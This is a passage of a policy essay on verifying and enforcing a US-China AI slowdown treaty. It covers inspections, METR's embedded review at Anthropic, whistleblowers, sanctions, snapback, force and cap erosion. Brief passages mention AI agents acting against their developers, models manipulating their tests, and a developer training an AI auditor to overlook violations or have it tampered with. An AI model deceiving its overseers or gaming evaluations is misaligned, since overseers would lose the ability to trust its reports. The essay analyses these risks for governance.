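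How much sensor error inspectors can tolerate depends on the treaty's limits. If power readings at a site with 100,000 H100s are uncertain by 5%, the work of 5,000 chips could go unnoticed. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would need 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP but less than six days to reach 10^24. Sensors could be accurate enough for an agreement with a high cap long before they are accurate enough for MIRI's.

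Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to counter every method of cheating they identified, but they expect that a cheater could beat the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also note that most of the problems they list were getting little or no attention in early 2025. The main exceptions were $4.1 million in grants in 2024 and a further $2–10 million announced in 2025. Even the higher total would buy fewer than 500 H100s, so the slow progress is weak evidence of how hard the problems are.

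Each government will also need to trust that the sensors aren't spying on it or sabotaging its chips. The two sides could build them together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment helped arms control move forward.

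### Inspectors inside the company

An agreement might not have to wait for this technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, question employees, and look most closely at the jobs that use the most compute. Companies already keep most of these records.

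AI Frontiers underestimates how much it would matter if inspectors learned trade secrets. It accepts that they would, but argues that this would change little because employees move between companies and states can steal the rest. However, an inspector could ask the engineers to explain, while a spy gets fragments and may misunderstand them. The United States also has more to lose from mutual openness because its companies are ahead. A government that feared losing control of AI might still accept that loss, but American companies currently hide such information even from the American public.

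In Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators make pacing commitments verifiable, and he cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. American bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agencies own the resulting reports and decide who may read them. For a year after leaving their agency, senior examiners can't take a job at a bank they supervised. But having supervisors inside a bank doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023.

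### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has come closest to doing this job at an AI company. Its freedom to publish has grown during 2026. When METR (2026) summarised its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the text, although METR approved the final version. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Six people received company equipment and office space, while Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)).

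On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, without payment. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests. It supplied test scores for unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

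METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. The benchmark data alone gave a speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

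Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, because it could help other developers to speed up. METR kept control of its conclusions and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

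How much AI companies disclose depends partly on what they are asked. Earlier in 2026, METR studied the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. All four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. Companies seem more willing to reveal how a model misbehaves than how fast they are improving it, but a pacing agreement has to verify the rate of improvement.

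The public still learned something useful from the November assessment. In August Anthropic had reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic conceded that the factor might exceed two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

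The exercise went less well as a trial of treaty inspection. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. An auditor would need that figure to enforce the 15% cap Larsen and Dean proposed. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic offered one member of the team a job, which the person declined. It also reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could jeopardise its future access, whereas bank examiners don't need a bank's goodwill to return.

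Anthropic's redactions would be a larger problem under an international agreement. The public may be willing to trust METR's judgment, but Beijing would want to see the evidence, which Anthropic redacted to keep it from competitors. The US and Chinese governments would have to accept a common evaluator, accept a confidential test, or let each other's inspectors see the redacted material.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

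Employees could reveal violations that no outsider would find, and many employees would know about them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94%.

To make reporting more likely, Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read, in confidence, what their employer has told the inspectors, so that they can spot false statements. They also recommend anonymous reporting, financial rewards, and regular in-person meetings so that a company can't easily cut its staff off.

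California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. A treaty would have to protect people who report their own government to foreign inspectors, which most countries would treat as espionage. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison.

Inspectors can interview people who haven't volunteered information. Asking several people the same agreed questions and comparing their answers makes a false story harder to maintain. Before the 2003 war, however, many Iraqi scientists would not speak to UN inspectors unless an official or a tape recorder was present. An agreement could give inspectors the right to interview people privately, perhaps abroad with their families accompanying them on the trip, but frightened employees may still want a witness present.

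### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and production of germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then greatly expanded its secret programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued for years about whether this was true. Firm evidence of the wider programme came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

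Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. If each had had even a 0.1% chance of exposing it, it would almost certainly have come out much earlier. The calculation for GPT-4 is therefore reliable only where people can speak out without ruining their lives, and applying it to a secret project in an authoritarian state would be unwise.

The programme was also hard to expose because the same laboratories, microbes and skills can be used to make both vaccines and weapons. When American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they saw much that alarmed them, but their hosts offered a peaceful explanation for everything. The problem would be worse for a ban on AI research, such as Article VIII of MIRI's draft, because a better training method can begin as a few lines of mathematics and the draft does not require researchers to report small experiments. Inspectors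 would be more likely to detect the work later, when researchers test the method on thousands of chips.

Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the draft would expose the secrets of American companies and laboratories without catching cheats, the dilemma Coe and Vaynman describe.

### When AI does the research

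Automation weakens the checks that depend on people. If each person still has a 1% chance of reporting a secret project, cutting its staff from 287 to 30 lowers the chance that somebody reports it from 94% to 26%. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. A violator could remove this behaviour, but the people it needed to do so might reveal the violation.

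Faster AI research also leaves inspectors less time. Anthropic was working at twice its former pace, so during METR's eleven-week assessment it made about as much progress as it would once have made in 22 weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Annual inspections would soon be too slow, and raising an alarm within days would require automatic monitoring.

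On the other hand, AI agents that do research can leave much better records than human researchers. A company can log every instruction, experiment and line of reasoning that an agent produces, while nobody can inspect a scientist's thoughts. A research ban might therefore be easier to verify in a fully automated laboratory than in a university, if the laboratory runs on declared chips and the logs are complete. Inspectors would need AI to search the logs, because no human team could read so much text.

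Anthropic has tried something like this on itself. It gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check whether a draft risk report misrepresented or omitted anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the review took 24 minutes. The review found the relevant section largely faithful. In criticisms that Anthropic published, it called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had redacted an especially informative incident.

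A developer that wanted to cheat could train its own model to overlook evidence of violations, so under a treaty each government would probably insist on using its own AI auditor. An AI auditor's great advantage over a human inspector is that its operators can erase its memory before it leaves the building. The host would still have to make sure that the auditor's report contained no hidden secrets, and the inspecting government would need to know that nobody had tampered with the auditor while it was inside.

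## What would make breaking the agreement costly?

In the first payoff table, two developers who both slow down get 3 each, and one who races alone gets 4, so a developer gains 1 by cheating. Suppose inspectors catch a cheater with probability p, and the other parties then impose a loss of F. Cheating is then worth 4 − pF on average, so restraint is the better choice if pF is greater than 1. The loss must exceed 2 if the chance of getting caught is one half, and 5 if it is one in five.

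Wagman (2026), who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact can work without trust if cheating is easy enough to detect and has serious enough consequences to make compliance rational. Martin and Kelly (2026) go further in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, arguing that mutual restraint is already the rational choice for each state. If so, modest penalties would be enough to settle any remaining doubts.

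### When the prize is too large

A government may believe that superintelligence would make it permanently the dominant power. If it values that gain at 1,000 instead of 1, the expected penalty (p × F) must exceed 1,000 to deter it, and no trade sanction is that severe.

Penalties work much better if the other parties also stop the project, because a violator who gets caught then gains nothing from it. If undetected cheating is worth 1,000 to a violator, the chance of detection is p, and the penalty is F, then complying is the better choice when p × F is greater than (1 − p) × 1,000.

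| Chance of getting caught | Loss needed if cheating gains 1 | Loss needed if it gains 1,000 | Loss needed if it gains 1,000 but detection stops the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1,111 | 111 |
| 99% | 1.01 | 1,010 | 10 |

If the prize is unlimited, no finite penalty will deter a government that has any chance of escaping detection. But few governments would think the gamble was worth any penalty once they considered the danger to themselves. Suppose a government gives its secret project a 60% chance of gaining 1,000 and a 40% chance of a disaster that loses it 2,000. It expects to lose 200 on average, so it needs no penalty to hold back. Penalties therefore matter most for governments that have some fear of losing control of AI, but not enough to stop on their own.

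### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a violator needs to achieve a decisive result after breaking the agreement. Punishment has to take effect within that time, because afterwards the violator may be too strong to punish. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy. The 2015 agreement with Iran was meant to keep the country at least a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal.

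Nobody knows the breakout time for superintelligence, but the training time it includes is easy to calculate. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed completes a 10^26 FLOP training run in 29 days. Under the MIRI draft treaty, an accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and it must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a call for inspection. If the treaty's council takes two days to decide, inspectors arrive eight days after the complaint. The run would finish that same day if the violation had gone unnoticed for its first three weeks.

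A finished training run is not yet a decisive result, and the violator might need many more months of research to reach one, but it would start from models that already do much of that research.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving AI chips in use may make breakout too fast for anyone to intervene. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would end the use of existing AI, and because they are optimistic that good monitoring and political will can make up for the shorter breakout time.

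Governments can also gain time by setting an earlier threshold for a breach. Wagman wants them to agree on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models trying to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in compute use. Specified work would slow or pause when these signs appeared, before the dangerous capability existed.

### A ladder of responses

| Response | Who can act | How fast | Is the threat believable against a nuclear power? |
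|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation and challenge inspection | Any member can complain, and the council orders the inspection | Days | Yes, but the suspect may refuse entry |
| Loss of chips and cloud access | Countries that host chip makers and data centres | Hours for cloud access, years for chips | Yes against China, less so against the United States |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Any large economy | Days to impose, months or years to hurt | Partly, because both sides lose |
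| Release of the other parties from their limits | Any member | At once in law, months in practice | Yes, but it may end the agreement |
| Sabotage | States with strong intelligence services | Minutes, after months or years of preparation | Yes, if the damage is limited |
| Force | A few armed forces | Hours or days | Doubtful |

The MIRI draft makes the lowest step too easy to block. A challenge inspection needs a consensus of the council, whose initial members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. The version of the draft that accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* needed only a majority of a 15-member council. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes inspections even harder to block. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused has a vote. An AI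 treaty would do well to copy this rule. To limit harassment, both versions of the draft cap challenge inspections at 20 per country per year.

It is hard to take away a violator's hardware. The council can order a country to give up its chips, but it relies on people in that country to hand them over. Members can refuse to supply new chips, but if a tenth of the existing ones fail each year, the violator will still have 90% of them after a year. Closing its accounts with foreign cloud companies works far faster, but only affects computing that it rents abroad. A coalition would also struggle to use these measures against the United States, since American companies design most AI chips and own much of the cloud, and Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to stop supplying a country they depend on for their security.

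The threat of sanctions on a nuclear power is credible, but the sanctions are often too weak to change its behaviour. Within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. Russia's economy shrank slightly that year and grew again the next, and the war went on. Sanctions deter smaller countries more. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering. No treaty obliges banks to avoid these countries, but many become more cautious. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that a listing reduces a country's capital inflows by about 7.6% of its GDP. A similar list for AI could pressure a country that hosts an illegal data centre, though probably not China.

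The most believable threat may be that everyone else will start racing again. In the first payoff table, a party whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it does better by carrying out the threat. The violator's payoff then falls from 3 to 1 in each round that the race continues. Losing 2 in a single round deters cheating if the chance of detection is above one half, and losing 4 over two rounds deters it if the chance is above one quarter. International law allows a party to suspend its own obligations in this way if another party's serious breach radically changes the position of everyone in the treaty.

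If one party breaks the agreement, the others are free to race again, but they have to catch up. If they stopped work for two years while the violator continued in secret, that freedom may not help them much. Governments can also take a long time to respond even when they are sure of a breach. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles but did not leave the treaty until 2019. On MIRI's view, a renewed AI race would also bring back the danger that the agreement exists to prevent.

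### What snapback did to Iran

Somebody has to decide to impose a penalty, and the violator's allies may block that decision. A snapback rule is meant to solve this problem by making suspended penalties return automatically unless the parties vote to stop them.

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions through Resolution 2231. Normally, nine of the Council's fifteen members must vote for sanctions, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, China and Russia) can veto them. Under Resolution 2231, however, if a party complained of "significant non-performance", the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any Western permanent member could veto that resolution, and Russia and China had no veto over the return of sanctions. JURIST's *UN Security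 Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* describes how Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in 2025.

They complained on 28 August. On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining (United Nations). A second attempt, to extend the relief, failed a week later by the same margin (United Nations, 2025). The sanctions returned on 27 September. They included an arms embargo, limits on missile development, asset freezes, travel bans and a ban on transfers of nuclear technology (Massoud, 2025, *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*).

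Snapback got around the veto as designed, but making other countries apply the sanctions was harder. The Council was also supposed to revive a panel of experts to report on violations, but it has to appoint the experts by consensus, and for a year it could not agree on them. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although eleven members voted for it (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The sanctions remain in force, according to *Russia and China block the extension of sanctions monitoring against Iran* (i24NEWS, 2026).

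Russia denies that the old UN sanctions on Iran have returned. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports the Russian delegation's argument that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council had finished with the matter. France replied that the sanctions had legally returned three weeks before that date. A country that accepts Russia's reading has no reason to enforce them.

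The sanctions did not restore Iran's compliance either. On 9 September 2026 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for breaking its nuclear obligations (Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). According to Anadolu Agency, Britain accused Iran of accelerating its enrichment and barring inspectors.

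Iran is an imperfect test of snapback, though. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions while Iran was still complying, so Iran lost much of its reward for doing so. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. Britain, France and Germany opened a formal dispute in January 2020 but did not trigger snapback until August 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

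An AI agreement could use the same rule with three changes. The period should be much shorter than 30 days, because the 10^26 FLOP training run above takes about that long. The accusing countries should control the penalties, such as chip licences and cloud access, so that they can apply them without Russia's help. Inspectors should automatically keep their mandate and budget once the penalties return.

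Automatic penalties also make false accusations more dangerous. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran, two years after leaving the nuclear agreement, and most members of the Security Council replied that it no longer had the right. If a government could suspend a rival's chip supply just by complaining, it might do so in an unrelated trade dispute. Requiring the accuser to suspend some of its own privileges while inspectors investigate would discourage this.

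### When is force legal?

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise it, and a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

The UN Security Council could act against a small country that tried to build superintelligence, as it did when it sanctioned North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, but China and the United States would each veto a resolution against themselves. A small violator might also be safe if it had a permanent member as its patron.

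Self-defence is a poor fit too, because training a model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. The classic test, from an American diplomatic letter of the 1840s, requires a need that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Some governments read this test more loosely and would allow a strike when it is the last chance to stop the attack. A government that thought a rival was about to finish an uncontrollable system could use that argument. But when Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building a bomb, the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

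A treaty can't lift the UN Charter's ban on using force against a country that never joined the treaty, because treaties bind only the states that consent to them. Members might agree in advance not to treat force against one another as aggression, but the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. Advance consent also has a bad precedent in Cyprus. In 1960 Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved the right to take action there for the sole purpose of restoring the country's constitutional order. Turkey cited this right when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still there.

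Law alone would not stop a government that believed its survival was at stake, but whether an action is legal affects which other countries will help. A coalition that illegally bombed a non-member could lose the cooperation of countries whose ports, banks and intelligence it needed.

### MIRI's protective actions

Article XII of the MIRI draft explicitly authorises force. If there is "credible evidence" that anyone is developing superintelligence or imminently intends to, any member may take necessary and proportionate "protective actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Members may use these only as a last resort and, except in an emergency, must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

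The article also sets limits:

- The attacking state must publish a statement that names its targets and says what would end the attack.
- It must minimise harm to civilians where practical.
- It may not seek territory, resources or a change of government.
- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended.
- The council reviews each attack afterwards and can penalise an improper one.

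Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions. The article also applies to non-members, who make no such promise. The commentary on the version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares a superintelligence built by a non-member to a full-scale nuclear war and says members must treat it accordingly.

The treaty's weakest part is that it lets one state judge the evidence and attack before anybody reviews its decision. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist, even though they had far more time to check than a state would have here. A later finding by the council would not undo the damage, and a council led by the United States and China is unlikely to condemn either of them. The treaty would be safer if it required at least two governments that distrust each other to agree on the evidence.

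### Deterrence through sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state knows this, none tries.

The sabotage would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, rivals could openly attack power stations and cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. AI projects are vulnerable because large clusters are hard to hide and easy to damage.

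This form of deterrence addresses the problem of an unlimited prize by threatening to take it away. But it has to work before the training run finishes, since a model that fits on a portable drive can survive the loss of its data centre. The attackers also have to know which project is dangerous. This is harder than detecting a nuclear attack, which is obvious within minutes, because a breakthrough in training methods may show no outward sign.

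Stuxnet, the best-known act of sabotage against a weapons programme, had modest results. The computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly made, took years to prepare. It wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them within about a year. Delaying AI development by even a few months could be useful if diplomats used the time well, but sabotage is unlikely to replace an agreement.

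### Would these threats start a war?

The main objection to both plans is that they could cause the catastrophe they are meant to prevent. Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear programmes only in countries that had no nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's programme before its first test in 1964 and decided not to. China now has hundreds of warheads, so a threat to bomb its data centres may not be believable, and carrying it out could be disastrous. However, a nuclear power does not answer every attack with nuclear weapons. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed nuclear-capable Russian bombers, and Russia responded with conventional weapons.

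Scher and colleagues reply that states have always taken such actions when they felt threatened, whatever their treaties allowed. They think stating the consequences clearly strengthens deterrence and makes it possible to write down limits on the use of force. They also hope governments will wait for a ruling before they act, because the deadlines are set in hours and days.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage already exists. To make it less dangerous, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals check what happens in those data centres.

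These replies are partly convincing. A government that expected a rival to gain permanent dominance would consider an attack, and both sides are better off knowing that beforehand. But a written right to attack could make an attack easier to justify at home.

Suppose a secret project has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and bombing it has a 3% chance of starting a nuclear war. Someone who believes both figures might accept the risk of war if the bombing would end the project for good. If the evidence that such a project exists is wrong half the time, bombing lowers the chance of everyone being killed by the project by an average of only 5 percentage points. If the violator can also rebuild underground within a year, the reduction is much smaller, and the risk of war is still 3%.

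Events in Iran suggest that the second case deserves more attention. Within two weeks of the American strikes in June 2025, Iran suspended its cooperation with nuclear inspectors, so the attackers knew less about the surviving programme than before.

Deterrence seems less likely to cause a war by mistake under a treaty than without one. A treaty gives governments a definite breach to look for, such as an unregistered computing cluster, and gives a wrongly suspected state a way to show that it has complied. Without a treaty, each state has to guess how much progress its rivals will tolerate.

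### Penalties on companies and people

Governments can also punish the companies and researchers who do the prohibited work. Fines have to be large to matter. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, which would come to $29 million over a 29-day training run on 100,000 H100s. That is about 1% of the $3 billion the chips would cost at $30,000 each. Confiscating the chips would be a much stronger penalty.

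Individuals are easier to deter than governments, because an engineer who helps a state dominate the world doesn't personally gain that power. Even if the state values the prize at 1,000, its employees expect a salary and perhaps a bonus, and a few years in prison would outweigh both. There are also few people to deter. Scher and colleagues cite David Luan, who headed Amazon's research on human-level AI and estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge budget.

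The MIRI draft leaves each country to set penalties severe enough to deter its own researchers. It also raises the possibility of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity, which the International Criminal Court could try, though neither the United States nor China belongs to the court.

These penalties work only against people who defy their government. In 2004 the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed on television to selling nuclear technology abroad. Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day and never let American investigators question him.

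*Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, argues that an independent regulator with real penalties would not work in China, because powerful officials and the businesses they support would not tolerate it. That is probably true of projects the leadership wants, but China can punish scientists quickly when it disapproves of their work. In 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui, who had created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison. An agreement would depend on Beijing wanting the ban enforced, which is one more reason to aim the main penalties at the state.

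Researchers who lose their jobs because of a halt may also need a reason not to work for a violator. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center, funded by the United States and other governments, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. Paying a few thousand AI researchers well would cost far less than any of the sanctions above.

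## Who would run the agreement, change its limits and end it?

Somebody has to approve inspections, grant exemptions and adjust the rules as AI changes. The United States and China could do this through a joint commission. Governments could also leave it to a network of their national AI institutes, or set up a new international agency.

| | US-China commission | Network of national institutes | New international agency |
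|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Two at first | Countries with a capable institute | Any state that joins |
| Voting | Both must agree | Each institute decides at home, unless the treaty requires a joint vote | Majority of an elected board |
| Staff | Officials on loan from both governments | National civil servants | International civil servants |
| Funding | The two governments | National budgets | Dues from all members |
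| Access to secrets | Each side sees what the other hands over | Each institute sees mainly its own country's models | Inspectors see what the treaty allows and must keep it confidential |

A commission is the quickest to create, but neither side can outvote the other. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1972 to deal with complaints about their arms control treaties. In 1983 the United States complained that a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the treaty on missile defences, but the Soviet Union did not admit the breach until 1989.

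Scholefield and colleagues would give a network of national institutes the power to pause development. Some institutes already employ people who test frontier models, so the network would need few new staff. But each institute depends on a government that may want its own companies to win, and China would be unlikely to trust an American institute's assurance that an American model is safe. Governments formed such a network in November 2024, but China was not among the ten founding members. The Existential Risk Observatory also wants the treaty to cover military models, so a civilian institute would need access to some of its country's most closely guarded systems.

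An agency like the IAEA could run the agreement. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff and a board of 35 countries that decides most questions by simple majority, so the board can act against a member that objects, as it did with Iran. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) wants a broad body with authority to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems. The states most exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons would help set its standards. Ryan argues that inspectors need to see inside rival countries, and that countries will cooperate more readily with rules they helped write. Both points seem right, but a broad agency takes time to set up. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it began work in 1957.

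### The governing bodies in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft combines a two-country commission with a technical agency. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, sets policy and the budget and appoints a Director-General for four years, renewable once. The Council acts only by consensus. The Director-General runs the Coalition Technical Body, whose divisions control research, track chips and check how owners use them. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may join the Council, but they want to keep it small so it can respond quickly.

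Only Council members fund the regular budget. This spares poorer countries the cost, but either power could cripple the agency by withholding its share. The United States has often paid its UN dues late. A fee on registered chips would be more reliable. At $10 a year for each H100-equivalent, a world stock of 50 million would raise $500 million, about as much as the IAEA's regular budget.

The technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Other members get much less. When the body tests a model, for example, it may tell them which tests it ran and give them a summary of the results.

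The technical body can change the training caps, the size of cluster that owners must register and the boundaries of banned research, but either Council member can veto a change. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can make the change immediately, but it lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

Scher and colleagues say that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. But it also makes the limits hard to tighten, which is probably the greater danger, because a fixed cap gets weaker every year.

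### How fast does a fixed cap weaken?

If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, then after five years a cap of 10^24 FLOP will allow capabilities that require 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today (3^5 = 243).

The threefold rate comes from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about the same rate from the falling prices of open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold.

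Other recent estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess was about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Ho's figure includes improvements in post-training, the training that follows a model's initial run, which earlier estimates mostly missed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025, and a forecast of about 20-fold over the following year. Gundlach's estimate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is lower, at 1.6-fold a year if the data and the size of the model stay the same.

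| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 10^24 FLOP run would match after five years | Time until it matches today's 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 10^25 | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4 years |
| 10-fold | 10^29 | 2 years |
| 20-fold | 3.2 × 10^30 | 18 months |

Ho's tenfold rate is probably the best current estimate, although Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". At that rate, developers under a cap set well below the frontier could match today's largest models after about two years. The five-year figure is much less reliable because these estimates mostly measure how little compute developers needed to match models that already existed, and no one has built a model with 10^29 FLOP.

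A cap would also slow the erosion, because some improvements help only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grew with the amount of compute. For small runs of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better methods may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20, whereas an earlier study had estimated a factor of 22,000 overall. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from using a few good methods at ever larger scale, and a cap would prevent that growth in scale.

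Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that progress is roughly half as fast if compute stays fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Applying that slowdown to Ho's estimate would give about 3.2-fold progress a year, close to the original threefold. However, 10^18 FLOP is a millionth of the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24, so the slowdown at that cap could be quite different.

### What would a research ban change?

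A research ban should slow the erosion of the cap further, but nobody knows by how much. If the ban made progress take ten times as long, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 1.26-fold a year instead of Ho's tenfold. After five years, a run at the 10^24 FLOP cap would match a 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP run today. If progress took only twice as long, it would match a 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP run today.

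The draft's list of approved techniques is meant to keep newly invented algorithms out of monitored runs, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. An algorithm discovered in secret would then be useful only in runs too small to monitor or on hidden chips.

Data is harder to freeze. Ho thinks better data may account for most of the recent progress. One source of better data is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. The MIRI draft leaves existing frontier models in use, so they could keep producing training data for smaller models unless the approved list excluded this.

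The draft lets the technical body test models trained under the cap, so it could measure the cap's erosion instead of forecasting it. It could then propose a lower cap, which either Council member could veto. A safer rule would lower the cap by a set factor every year unless the Council agreed to leave it unchanged, so a deadlock would tighten the limit.

### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its limits

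Governments have accepted this sort of automatic change before. Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), members can adjust the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind everyone without fresh ratification:

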